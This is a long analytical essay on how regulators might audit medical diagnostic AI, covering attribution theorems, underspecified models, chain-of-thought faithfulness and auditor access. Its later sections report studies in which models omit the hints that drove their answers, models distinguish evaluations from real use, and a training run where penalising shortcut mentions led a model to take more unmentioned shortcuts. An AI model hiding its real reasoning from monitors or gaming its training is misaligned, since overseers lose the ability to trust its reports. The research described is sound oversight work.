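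Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this kind of difference using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the hardware that runs it. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. The two programs share a goal but not an algorithm, so a description of the comparing program would predict every output of the other program but be wrong about how that program works.

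A law about behaviour rarely needs to distinguish between models with identical outputs. If a rule limits how often a model may miss pneumonia, or requires that a hospital marker not change the diagnosis, two models that give the same output on every possible X-ray either both comply or both break it, and every patient would get the same result from either model.

The difference can matter once the provider changes the model. Suppose one network contains units that detect the marker and units in later layers that exactly cancel their effect. Its outputs match those of a network that never detects the marker. If the provider retrains the last layers for a new scanner, the cancellation may fail and the marker may start to affect diagnoses.

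If a law regulates the procedure itself, input-output evidence can't always settle whether a system complies. A credit-scoring program that adds points for an applicant's nationality and later subtracts them gives the same scores as one that never reads the nationality, but only the first has used that information. The AI Act's human oversight rule, Article 14, is a less clear case. It requires that overseers can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a high-risk system, and Kästner and Crook argue that this requires knowing how the trained system works inside. One could reply that capacities and limitations are facts about behaviour, so two models with identical outputs share them.

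### Models that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

In practice, an authority can establish only that two models agree on the images it tried, not that they agree on every input. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how much such models can differ on other inputs. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

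Models trained on the same data will probably all learn a shortcut that the data reward, such as the marker. D'Amour and colleagues found that they can also have different weaknesses, even when they are trained in the same way.

Researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random weights at the start of the final training stage. On 287 images from a type of camera that was not in the training data, the copies' AUCs varied more than on the standard test set of 3,712 images, and by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies reported about equally accurate probabilities on each of the four familiar camera types, but their accuracy clearly differed on the new one. An authority could not have determined which copy to trust with the new camera by testing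 them only on the familiar ones.

A similar experiment with ten skin-condition models gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between copies more than chance would suggest for one skin type (p = 0.03), but not for the other three types examined. With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in nine, and D'Amour and colleagues call the finding exploratory. Their results on ordinary photographs are much clearer. Fifty copies of one network averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

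Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) found disagreement on familiar kinds of images too. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, they trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on five types of medical image, including X-rays. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Only two of the 1,000 models were significantly less accurate than the best copy of the same design trained on the same images. Yet the share of images on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. These figures count an image even if only one copy in 50 differed from the rest, so two copies picked at random would disagree less often. Also, when the test set is small, a real difference in accuracy may not be statistically significant.

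An authority examines one finished model, so it need not consider the copies that the provider could have trained instead. But because such copies can disagree, there is a further reason to repeat an audit after retraining, even if the provider used the same images and reports the same accuracy. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several copies together and referring a patient to a doctor when the copies disagree. They also found that larger networks gave more stable diagnoses only where the extra size improved accuracy, which it did not for X-rays.

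More testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For any finite set of test images, some possible model gives the expected outputs on all of them and different outputs elsewhere. Suppose a model outputs 0.10 whenever three particular pixels have three particular brightness values. If every value were equally likely, about one image in 17 million would trigger this output. An authority that tested a million images would have only a 6% chance of seeing it.

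A fault this rare would harm few patients unless someone triggered it deliberately. The upper limits on failure rates described earlier also hold no matter how strange the model is, but only for the population the authority sampled at random. A fault that was rare in that population may become common at a new hospital or with a new scanner.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the conditions in which people will use the model. They compare groups of patients, test on data from a changed setting, and alter individual inputs. An authority can run all three kinds of test with black-box access, but only for conditions it has thought of.

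### Attributions that leave local behaviour open

Attribution is supposed to help an auditor who has not thought of the right test. But even exact scores can fail to show how the model behaves near the image they explain. Suppose *x* measures the density of an opacity, with 0 for clear lungs and 1 for the patient's X-ray, and two invented models respond to it as follows:

Model A: *f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.4*x*

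Model B: *f*(*x*) = 0.1 + 1.2*x* − 0.8*x*²

With clear lungs as the baseline, both models' outputs rise from 0.10 to 0.50. The opacity is the only feature, so Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign it the whole rise of 0.40. But at *x* = 1 the slope is 0.4 for Model A and 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 for Model B.

| Density of opacity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
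| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 1 (patient) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

If the hospital flags patients who score 0.50 or higher, Model A would flag someone with a slightly denser opacity and Model B would miss them. The auditor cannot learn this from the attribution of 0.40, but would from a single query at 1.1.

A marker can also score zero even though it affects the output. Suppose a model's output is 0.1 + 0.8*m* − 0.8*m*², where *m* is the marker's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The output is 0.10 both without the marker and at full brightness, so the marker scores zero, but at half brightness the output is 0.30.

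Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Identifying whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray is one of the tasks they have in mind. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if the method explained its function alone.
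- **A rich class of models.** The models that the auditor cannot rule out include ones that behave in either of the ways in question near the patient's X-ray and follow simple bent lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about, as in the example above.

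The theorem treats the auditor's question as a hypothesis test, for example whether the output is rising or falling. For any rule that answers from the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of recognising a falling model, and specificity is its lowest probability of recognising a rising one. If a rule recognises every falling model at least 80% of the time, it recognises some rising models at most 20% of the time. An auditor who ignored the map and answered "falling" at random 80% of the time would do equally well.

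Bilodeau and colleagues show that any local behaviour can occur together with any attribution. They fix a model's outputs near a patient's X-ray and then change its outputs further away, which alters the attribution but not the local behaviour. A model whose output rises as a feature increases near that X-ray can therefore give the feature the same attribution score as a model whose output falls.

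The theorem is about the worst case, so an attribution method might still work for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves and certain baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image experiments tested attributions for single pixels in small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, so they are weak evidence about a marker or an opacity that covers hundreds of pixels, although the theorem extends to groups of features.

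Plain gradients avoid the problem if the auditor asks only about a very small change. In the example, they are 0.4 and −0.4, so they correctly distinguish the two models. They can fail for larger changes, as explained earlier.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, they ask whether the output moves by more than 1% when the ten pixels of a watermark change by up to 5%. Under an assumed limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries at random pixel values would detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time and never flag an insensitive one. Their formula gives only 5 queries for a single pixel but about 200 million for 20 pixels. An authority with black-box access would also struggle to verify the assumed limit.

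The number is so large because the question covers every combination of pixel values. An authority needs only two queries to find out whether removing the marker changes a patient's result. The theorem is a good reason to reject a SHAP map as proof that a model ignores the marker, but the authority can usually get the answer another way.

### How far do the theorems reach?

The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or occlusion, because their scores do not add up to the change in output. It also does not cover a newer method for language models, presented in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which proves that the method is neither complete nor linear. The method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. But falling outside the theorem does not make a method reliable, and the evidence for Grad-CAM is still the mixed test results described earlier.

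In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) object to the assumptions themselves. They show that requiring completeness, linearity and a score of zero for any feature with no effect leaves little choice of attribution method. If a model is nearly linear, every sufficiently stable method that meets these conditions gives roughly the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. They propose keeping only linearity and building attributions from very simple functions. One such attribution is the model's average output when the feature keeps its value and all the others vary. This is 0.50 for both Model A and Model B, so dropping completeness does not by itself reveal which output is falling.

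*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) if the features are strongly correlated. If the opacity and the marker nearly always occur together, one retrained model may rely more on the opacity and an equally accurate one more on the marker. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them, so it is not stable. An authority auditing one finished product can do without stability, but a provider cannot promise that the ranking will stay the same after the next update.

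Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) go further in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November 2026. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other data that the prediction alone left possible. Gradients fail this test if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP fails it if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. So does any finite number of these explanations, even if an honest provider calculates them exactly. The same methods become informative if the user knows that the model is simple, for example that its gradient changes slowly or that the tree is shallow. A provider could therefore make a heatmap more useful by supplying evidence about the model's stability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that every such method depends on assumptions, which providers should report with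 the heatmap.

Günther and colleagues still accept explanations as aids for exploring data and finding bugs. Their proofs cover tables of numbers, not images. They also apply a strict standard, under which an explanation counts only if it rules something out with certainty.

By that standard, controlled input changes can fail too. Günther and colleagues call an edited X-ray that gets a different diagnosis a weak counterfactual, and it is uninformative about other X-rays if the model may be arbitrarily complex. The authority can get around this by testing many patients chosen at random. If painting out the marker changes the diagnosis for 60 of 200 patients, it would probably do so for between 24% and 36% of the population they came from. This estimate depends on how the authority chose the patients and requires no assumption about the model.

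### Must an explanation describe a mechanism?

Suppose the authority finds that painting out the marker lowers a patient's predicted probability from 0.90 to 0.40. Philosophers disagree about whether this finding explains the 0.90.

On one view, input-output evidence can explain a model's output, because to explain an event is to identify what it depended on. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) traces this idea to David Hume and David Lewis, for whom something is a cause of an effect if the effect would not have occurred without it. An explanation can then consist of an alternative event that would have prevented the effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly considers how a model's output would have differed under another intervention with everything else held fixed.

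The best argument for this view is that input-output tests answer the question people usually have, and others can check the answer. A patient wants to know whether the diagnosis would stand without the marker, and does not need to know whether one unit or a thousand detected it. The provider can repeat the authority's test. Tests of what a group of units represents are harder to repeat.

Supporters of mechanistic explanation want to know how the marker produced the change. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes a mechanism as a set of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a phenomenon. To explain a neural network, researchers would identify its working components, find out what each one does, and show how they combine to produce the output.

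The case for explaining a system's mechanisms is strongest in unfamiliar situations. Kästner and Crook accept that counterfactual explanations can tell people what to change to get a different decision, but argue that they don't let anyone predict how a system will behave in a new context. They imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness as CLIP, the image model that mistook a labelled apple for a phone. Ordinary reliability tests might never include a misleading label, but someone who knew that the same units responded to both words and objects could predict the failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model without a mechanistic explanation to an oracle, which people can trust only on external grounds such as its track record. The retinal models show that a good track record can be a poor guide to performance with a new camera.

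A defender of the dependence view can reply that the mechanism is valuable here because it predicts what would happen with a label, which is another fact about dependence. An auditor who thought of the label could find the same weakness with one query. Researchers also test claims about mechanisms by switching off a component and checking whether the output changes. Both sides therefore rely on interventions, but they disagree about whether interventions on the input are enough.

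Defining cause as simple dependence has a known problem with backup causes, as in the earlier example of a model that needs only one of the two features. If an X-ray has both the opacity and the marker, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so by this definition neither caused it. Removing both would reveal the overlap, but an auditor would try this only if they already suspected it.

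Looking inside a network may not yield a single explanation of its behaviour, which is a difficulty for the mechanistic view. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and several algorithms matched its internal states. Two experts with full access might therefore defend different mechanisms, each with good evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that there is a single correct explanation, but they acknowledge that their programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

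*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) takes the pluralist position that different types of explanation suit different purposes. One can explain a rainbow by deriving it from the laws of optics and the state of the atmosphere, or by tracing how raindrops bend sunlight. This seems the most sensible position for an authority. Evidence of dependence is enough to show that the marker changes diagnoses and to justify an order for correction. But an authority that needs to predict how the model will behave with an untested scanner has good reason to want evidence about the mechanism as well.

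EU data protection law contains elements of both views. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, concerns an Austrian customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the company responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. This seems to require an explanation of the mechanism. But the Court also said that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, and that simply handing over an algorithm would not be a sufficient explanation. The judgment interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, so it does not determine what a provider must explain to a market surveillance authority under the AI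 Act.

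## Do a language model's stated reasons explain its diagnosis?

Some newer diagnostic assistants use language models, which can give reasons for a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. These reasons are themselves an output of the network, so an authority has to test whether they faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, as it would with a heatmap. The test is needed even though the reasons often read like the mechanistic explanation that input-output tests cannot provide.

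Researchers disagree about how useful a model's stated reasons are. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, an analysis of the language model DeepSeek R1, finds that the model's written steps provide "a degree of interpretability that is crucial for medical applications". Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, equate the study of a medical model's reasoning behaviour with explainable AI. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer.

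### Reasons given before and after the answer

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, each based on the question and the text it has written so far. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer can therefore influence the answer. Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought, and companies train "reasoning models" such as DeepSeek R1 to write long ones.

If a doctor asks for a justification after the model has answered, the justification cannot have influenced the answer. It may still name the features the model used, but the model could also produce a plausible textbook argument for a diagnosis it reached some other way.

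A product may hide a long chain of thought and then display a short list of reasons followed by the diagnosis. If the hidden text already contained the diagnosis, the order on the screen wrongly suggests that the model produced the reasons first. An authority therefore needs to know whether the product hides any reasoning, and should ask the provider for a copy if it does.

### Two tests on one X-ray

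*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out that a model's internal reasoning may be extremely complex and difficult to determine, so researchers cannot simply compare it with the written reasons. Instead, they change the input or the written reasoning and measure the effect. In a hint test, they add a cue to the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasons mention the cue. In an editing test, they alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

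Suppose an assistant receives an X-ray and has to say whether the patient has pneumonia. It writes a sentence or two of reasoning, then "yes" or "no". An auditor chooses an X-ray with clear lungs and submits it 20 times without the hospital's marker and 20 times with it, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The invented results are:

| Version of the X-ray | "Yes" answers, out of 20 | "Yes" answers whose reasoning mentions the marker |
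|---|---|---|
| No marker | 2 | 0 |
| Marker | 17 | 0 |

When the assistant answers "yes", its reasoning usually describes a hazy opacity in the right lower lung, although there is none. The assistant fails the hint test because the marker changes its answer and its reasoning never mentions the marker.

In the editing test, the auditor changes "there is a hazy opacity" to "there is no opacity" in one of the 17 responses and has the model continue from there. If the answer changes from "yes" to "no", it depended on that sentence, and if it stays "yes", the sentence made no difference.

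An assistant can fail the hint test and pass the editing test. The marker could lead the model to write about an opacity, and that sentence could then lead the model to answer "yes". The stated reason would have contributed to the answer, but the text would not mention the marker that prompted it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

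An auditor can run the hint test with an ordinary user account. The editing test usually requires the model's weights, or an interface that lets the auditor write the start of the model's response, and it works only for reasoning that comes before the answer.

### Hint tests on general questions

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to the prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. These features influenced the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention them.

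Anthropic researchers applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more faithful. When training led models to exploit hints for a higher score, their chains of thought acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

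Young then tested 12 newer or comparable models with openly available weights on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. An authority therefore cannot treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model.

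Models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others: 79.4% of the time when the hint supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when they were told they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a short final response would leave out many details anyway. Either way, an authority that sees only the final response could miss most of the available evidence.

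### Hint tests on medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a hint stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

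The researchers accept that it may be unsurprising for the models to follow a hint that the user presented as fact. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is a more serious problem for an authority, because a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that the answer came from the hint. Software searched the explanations for references to the hint and may have missed subtle ones, so the explanations may have mentioned it somewhat more often than the measured rates suggest.

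The models were largely free of a bias similar to one from 2023. When the correct answer to each of three worked examples was option B, they wrongly chose B on the next question only 1% to 2% of the time. Results for old models are therefore a poor guide to which cues affect current ones.

Hints can also come from images. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, describe an experiment in which Moll and colleagues gave a chest X-ray model a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. Hints in text changed the model's explanations more than hints in the image did. If this holds for other models, a hospital marker in an image may show up less in the explanation than a written hint would.

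Faithfulness scores can be hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven types of misleading hint. Its score, as the formula is written, is the share of all hinted questions on which the model both follows the hint and acknowledges it. A model that follows 10 hints in 100 and acknowledges them all would score 10%, while one that follows 60 and acknowledges half would score 30%. Young's measure counts only changed answers, so it would give these models 100% and 50%. An authority should ask for the number of changed answers as well as the final score.

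### Removing the evidence that the text cites

Some researchers test the reasons a model gives by removing the matching evidence from the question. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the part of the question that supported each reasoning step, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed the clinical concepts that six models cited on 150 questions, and the answer changed 23.3% of the time.

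Despite these low figures, the models may have used the rest of the evidence. If a patient has a fever, a cough and an obvious lung opacity, a competent doctor would still diagnose pneumonia if the fever were removed from the record. Because other findings can support the same diagnosis when one is removed, Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on causal influence.

Redundant evidence might also explain a result that Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Removing a concept changed 21.2% of the answers that were originally correct, but 39.8% of the incorrect ones. The researchers suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts, but the questions that models answer correctly may instead contain more clues, so losing one is less likely to change the answer.

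Random variation may also have affected the figures. In the study's worked example, one of the concepts that supposedly changed the answer is DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis that does not appear in the case as printed, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. An auditor can check for random variation by resubmitting the unaltered question several times and counting how often the answer changes.

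### Does the answer follow edited reasoning?

Bhowal and Mahanta ran the editing test on LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two medical models that answer questions about images. They used 1,000 questions per model, but their main results cover only the half or so that had a fixed choice of answers, usually yes or no. Another language model changed one clinical detail in the medical model's reasoning, such as whether a mass was present, and identified which answer the edited text implied. The table shows how often the medical model then gave that answer.

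| How the researchers presented the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As the beginning of the model's own response | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As outside evidence in the question | 33.3% | 55.9% |

When the researchers reworded the reasoning without changing any clinical detail and presented it as the model's own, the answer changed in only 3.3% and 0.5% of cases, so new wording alone cannot explain the results. An auditor who could only paste the edited text into the question would have seriously underestimated its influence on LLaVA-Med.

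This is good evidence that written reasoning can affect a diagnosis, but it is weaker than it first appears. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 11 words. When the question is whether the heart is enlarged, changing "the heart appears enlarged" to "the heart appears normal" practically supplies the new answer. The models also followed some kinds of edit much less often, including swaps of left and right, where a mistake could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung. After these swaps, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer only 17% of the time and MedGemma 47%, although these figures come from just 29 and 38 questions.

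The editing test also cannot show that the reasoning came from the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) proposes measuring how many claims in the reasoning remain when the image is removed. If the assistant still describes an opacity in the right lower lung when given a blank image, that description is poor evidence that it detected one in the patient's X-ray.

### How training can hide shortcuts

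A provider might try to improve a model by penalising any mention of a shortcut in its reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google did this by accident. A penalty for shortcuts that earn a high training score without properly doing the task also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

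Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), says that this was a small training run and not part of any production model. It adds, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If shortcuts themselves rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions in the first run.

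Someone monitoring only the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The experiment did not involve diagnosis, but a provider of a medical assistant could make the same mistake by penalising every mention of a hospital's marker. An authority should therefore ask whether training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning. The provider would have to answer from its training records, because the finished model's outputs do not reveal this.

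### When the written steps do some of the work

A model's written reasoning is most likely to explain its answer when the task needs intermediate results. To calculate an antibiotic dose, for example, an assistant might estimate the patient's kidney function, look up the matching dose, adjust it for weight and divide it into daily portions. A model that cannot do all this before writing the first word of its answer has to write down some results and use them later. If an auditor changes the written estimate of kidney function and the final dose changes accordingly, the dose probably depends in part on the written calculation.

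Simple questions do not require written reasoning. A model may recognise a familiar description of pneumonia at once and then write an explanation that it did not need. Bolla and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For the model MiniMax-M2.5, removing a cited concept changed 3.5% of answers on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. But there were only 23 hard questions, and answers to hard questions may also be less stable for other reasons. A more capable model could also answer without written reasoning where a weaker one needs it, so an authority would need to repeat the editing test on each new version.

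Written reasoning can be useful even if it omits part of the computation. Young attributes this argument to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish a perfect record of the internal process from text that reliably accompanies dangerous behaviour. A chain of thought that often mentions shortcuts is worth having, provided nobody treats the absence of such a mention as proof of safety.

### What a mention or an omission proves

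If the model writes that the marker identifies a hospital with many pneumonia cases, the authority learns that the model can recognise the marker and associate it with the disease. This is a useful lead that the authority might not have thought of. The explanation does not prove that the marker changed the diagnosis, because a model can mention a cue and then reject it.

Young's results show that chains of thought can mention a hint much more often than they rely on it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a method based mainly on keywords counted 97.3% of the chains of thought as acknowledging it, but a language model that assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted only 53.9%. To find out whether the marker affects the diagnosis, the authority still has to compare the model's diagnoses of X-rays with and without it.

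The authority cannot infer that the marker had no influence just because the text does not mention it. The omission is stronger evidence the more often the model mentions cues that affect its diagnoses. Suppose the authority initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the marker influenced a diagnosis, and the model never mentions cues that had no effect. If the model mentions 25% of the cues that had an effect, the omission lowers the chance only to 43%. If it mentions 90% of them, the omission lowers the chance to 9%.

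Nobody has measured this rate for hospital markers, and in the hint tests it varied with the model and the cue. An authority could estimate it for one product by adding the marker to many X-rays and checking the text whenever the answer changed. But the answers alone would show whether the marker affects diagnoses. If it does and the reasoning omits it, the authority has found both a shortcut and an explanation that could lead a doctor to look for an opacity that does not exist.

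## Should authorities demand more than input-output evidence?

An authority can test the pneumonia model's diagnoses through an ordinary user account, along with any heatmaps or written reasons it produces. Researchers disagree about whether the authority should demand more than this. Some regard the ability to query the finished system as the minimum for an audit and often the best source of evidence. Others argue that auditors also need the weights, the training data and the development records. A third group doubts that authorisation should depend on explanations of any kind. They would authorise a system for a particular use if it performs well in independent tests, someone monitors it, and the authority can withdraw it.

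### The case for query access

Cen and Alur compare queries with three other kinds of evidence: the training data, the training procedure, and the model's "skeleton", which is its architecture without the weights. Models with the same data, procedure and skeleton can still behave differently, as the retinal experiment above showed. With a query, the authority tests the finished product itself.

Queries also work regardless of a system's design. An authority can send the same 500 X-rays to a convolutional network, a transformer and any later architecture, and compare the results without knowing how they work. It can cheaply repeat the test after every update, and the provider does not have to hand over its weights or its patients' images. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights could also inspect every component.

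Cen and Alur add that software is easier to audit than people. Recruiters who know about an audit can hide their preferences, but they consider the results of querying an AI system "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. That goes too far, since a provider could give the authority a special version of the system. Some language models can also tell a test from real use. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of evaluations from those of real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. An X-ray classifier would not normally have this ability, but a diagnostic assistant built on a language model might.

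Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, and describe a problem that an audit of the training procedure might have caught. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Cen and Alur still think that auditors often don't need access to the whole development pipeline, because nobody can tailor a large auditing programme to the details of every system.

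### What the weights add

Casper and colleagues reply that auditors who can only send queries have to guess which queries are relevant. Auditors who have the weights can use software to search for failures. The software starts with an X-ray of clear lungs, calculates which small pixel changes would raise the model's estimated probability of pneumonia fastest, makes them, and repeats this until the model reports the disease. If the changes concentrate in the corner where the marker usually appears, the auditor has reason to suspect that the model relies on the marker, even without having thought of that in advance. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box searches as indirect or inefficient versions of this calculation.

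The search can also produce faint speckles that no real X-ray contains, so a failure on such an image does not prove that patients are at risk. The dermatology audit described earlier reduced this problem by training its generators to keep the images realistic.

The weights also let an auditor check whether the model detects the marker at all. The auditor runs 1,000 X-rays through the model twice, with and without the marker, and saves the activations of a layer on which all later calculations depend. The auditor trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these activations alone whether the marker was present. If no probe can do this for new X-rays, the later layers probably receive no information about the marker, so it can hardly affect the diagnosis. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, and consider such a result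 stronger evidence than unremarkable outputs.

But a probe can fail because it is too simple. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried to erase information about the background from one layer of a network that classifies birds. A linear probe then had an AUC of 0.59, close to guessing, while a more flexible probe still exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may represent the marker without relying on it for the diagnosis.

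An auditor can also fine-tune the model to expose a dormant problem before the provider retrains it for a new scanner. For example, later units may be cancelling the effect of marker units.

### What the data and records add

An auditor with the training data can look for features that coincide with the disease. Suppose the pneumonia model's 10,000 training images break down as follows:

| Training images | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
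|---|---|---|---|
| With marker | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Without marker | 100 | 8,100 | 1.2% |

An image with the marker is about 41 times as likely to show a patient with pneumonia, so a model could considerably reduce its training errors by learning to recognise the marker. The auditor can make the same table for every detail that hospitals store with their images, such as the scanner, the date and whether the patient was in bed. The auditor can then test whether the finished model relies on the most suspicious details. These tables will not reveal a shortcut based on something nobody recorded, such as a slight difference in contrast, but the auditor could train a separate network to see whether the images alone identify the hospital.

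Development records help the authority choose its tests. If the provider tested its model at only two hospitals, the authority can pick a third. If the provider claims to have removed the marker's influence, the authority can compare the model before and after the correction. With the code and training settings, it could retrain the model on cropped images and measure the difference. Internal reports may also show that the provider knew about the marker.

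### What have interpretability methods found in medical models?

The sparse autoencoder is a popular tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. It rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports, and found the features easier to interpret than the model's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports features that match anatomy. However, a feature that people can name may not affect a diagnosis.

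Fel and colleagues, whose company Goodfire develops interpretability tools, went further and used such features to find and correct a shortcut in a model trained to detect pneumothorax. The shortcut was the chest drain mentioned earlier. In the 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with the disease had a drain and no other patient did, so a model could match the labels equally well by detecting the drain or the disease in the lung.

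The researchers selected the 120 internal features that best separated the two groups and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how likely each was to mark something other than the disease. It gave high ratings to 38, including features for drains, heart monitor leads, image borders, and printed text with side markers. Printed text with side markers is the kind of shortcut suspected in the pneumonia model, and nobody had told Claude to look for it. The researchers then retrained the final step of the model with a penalty for relying on these features.

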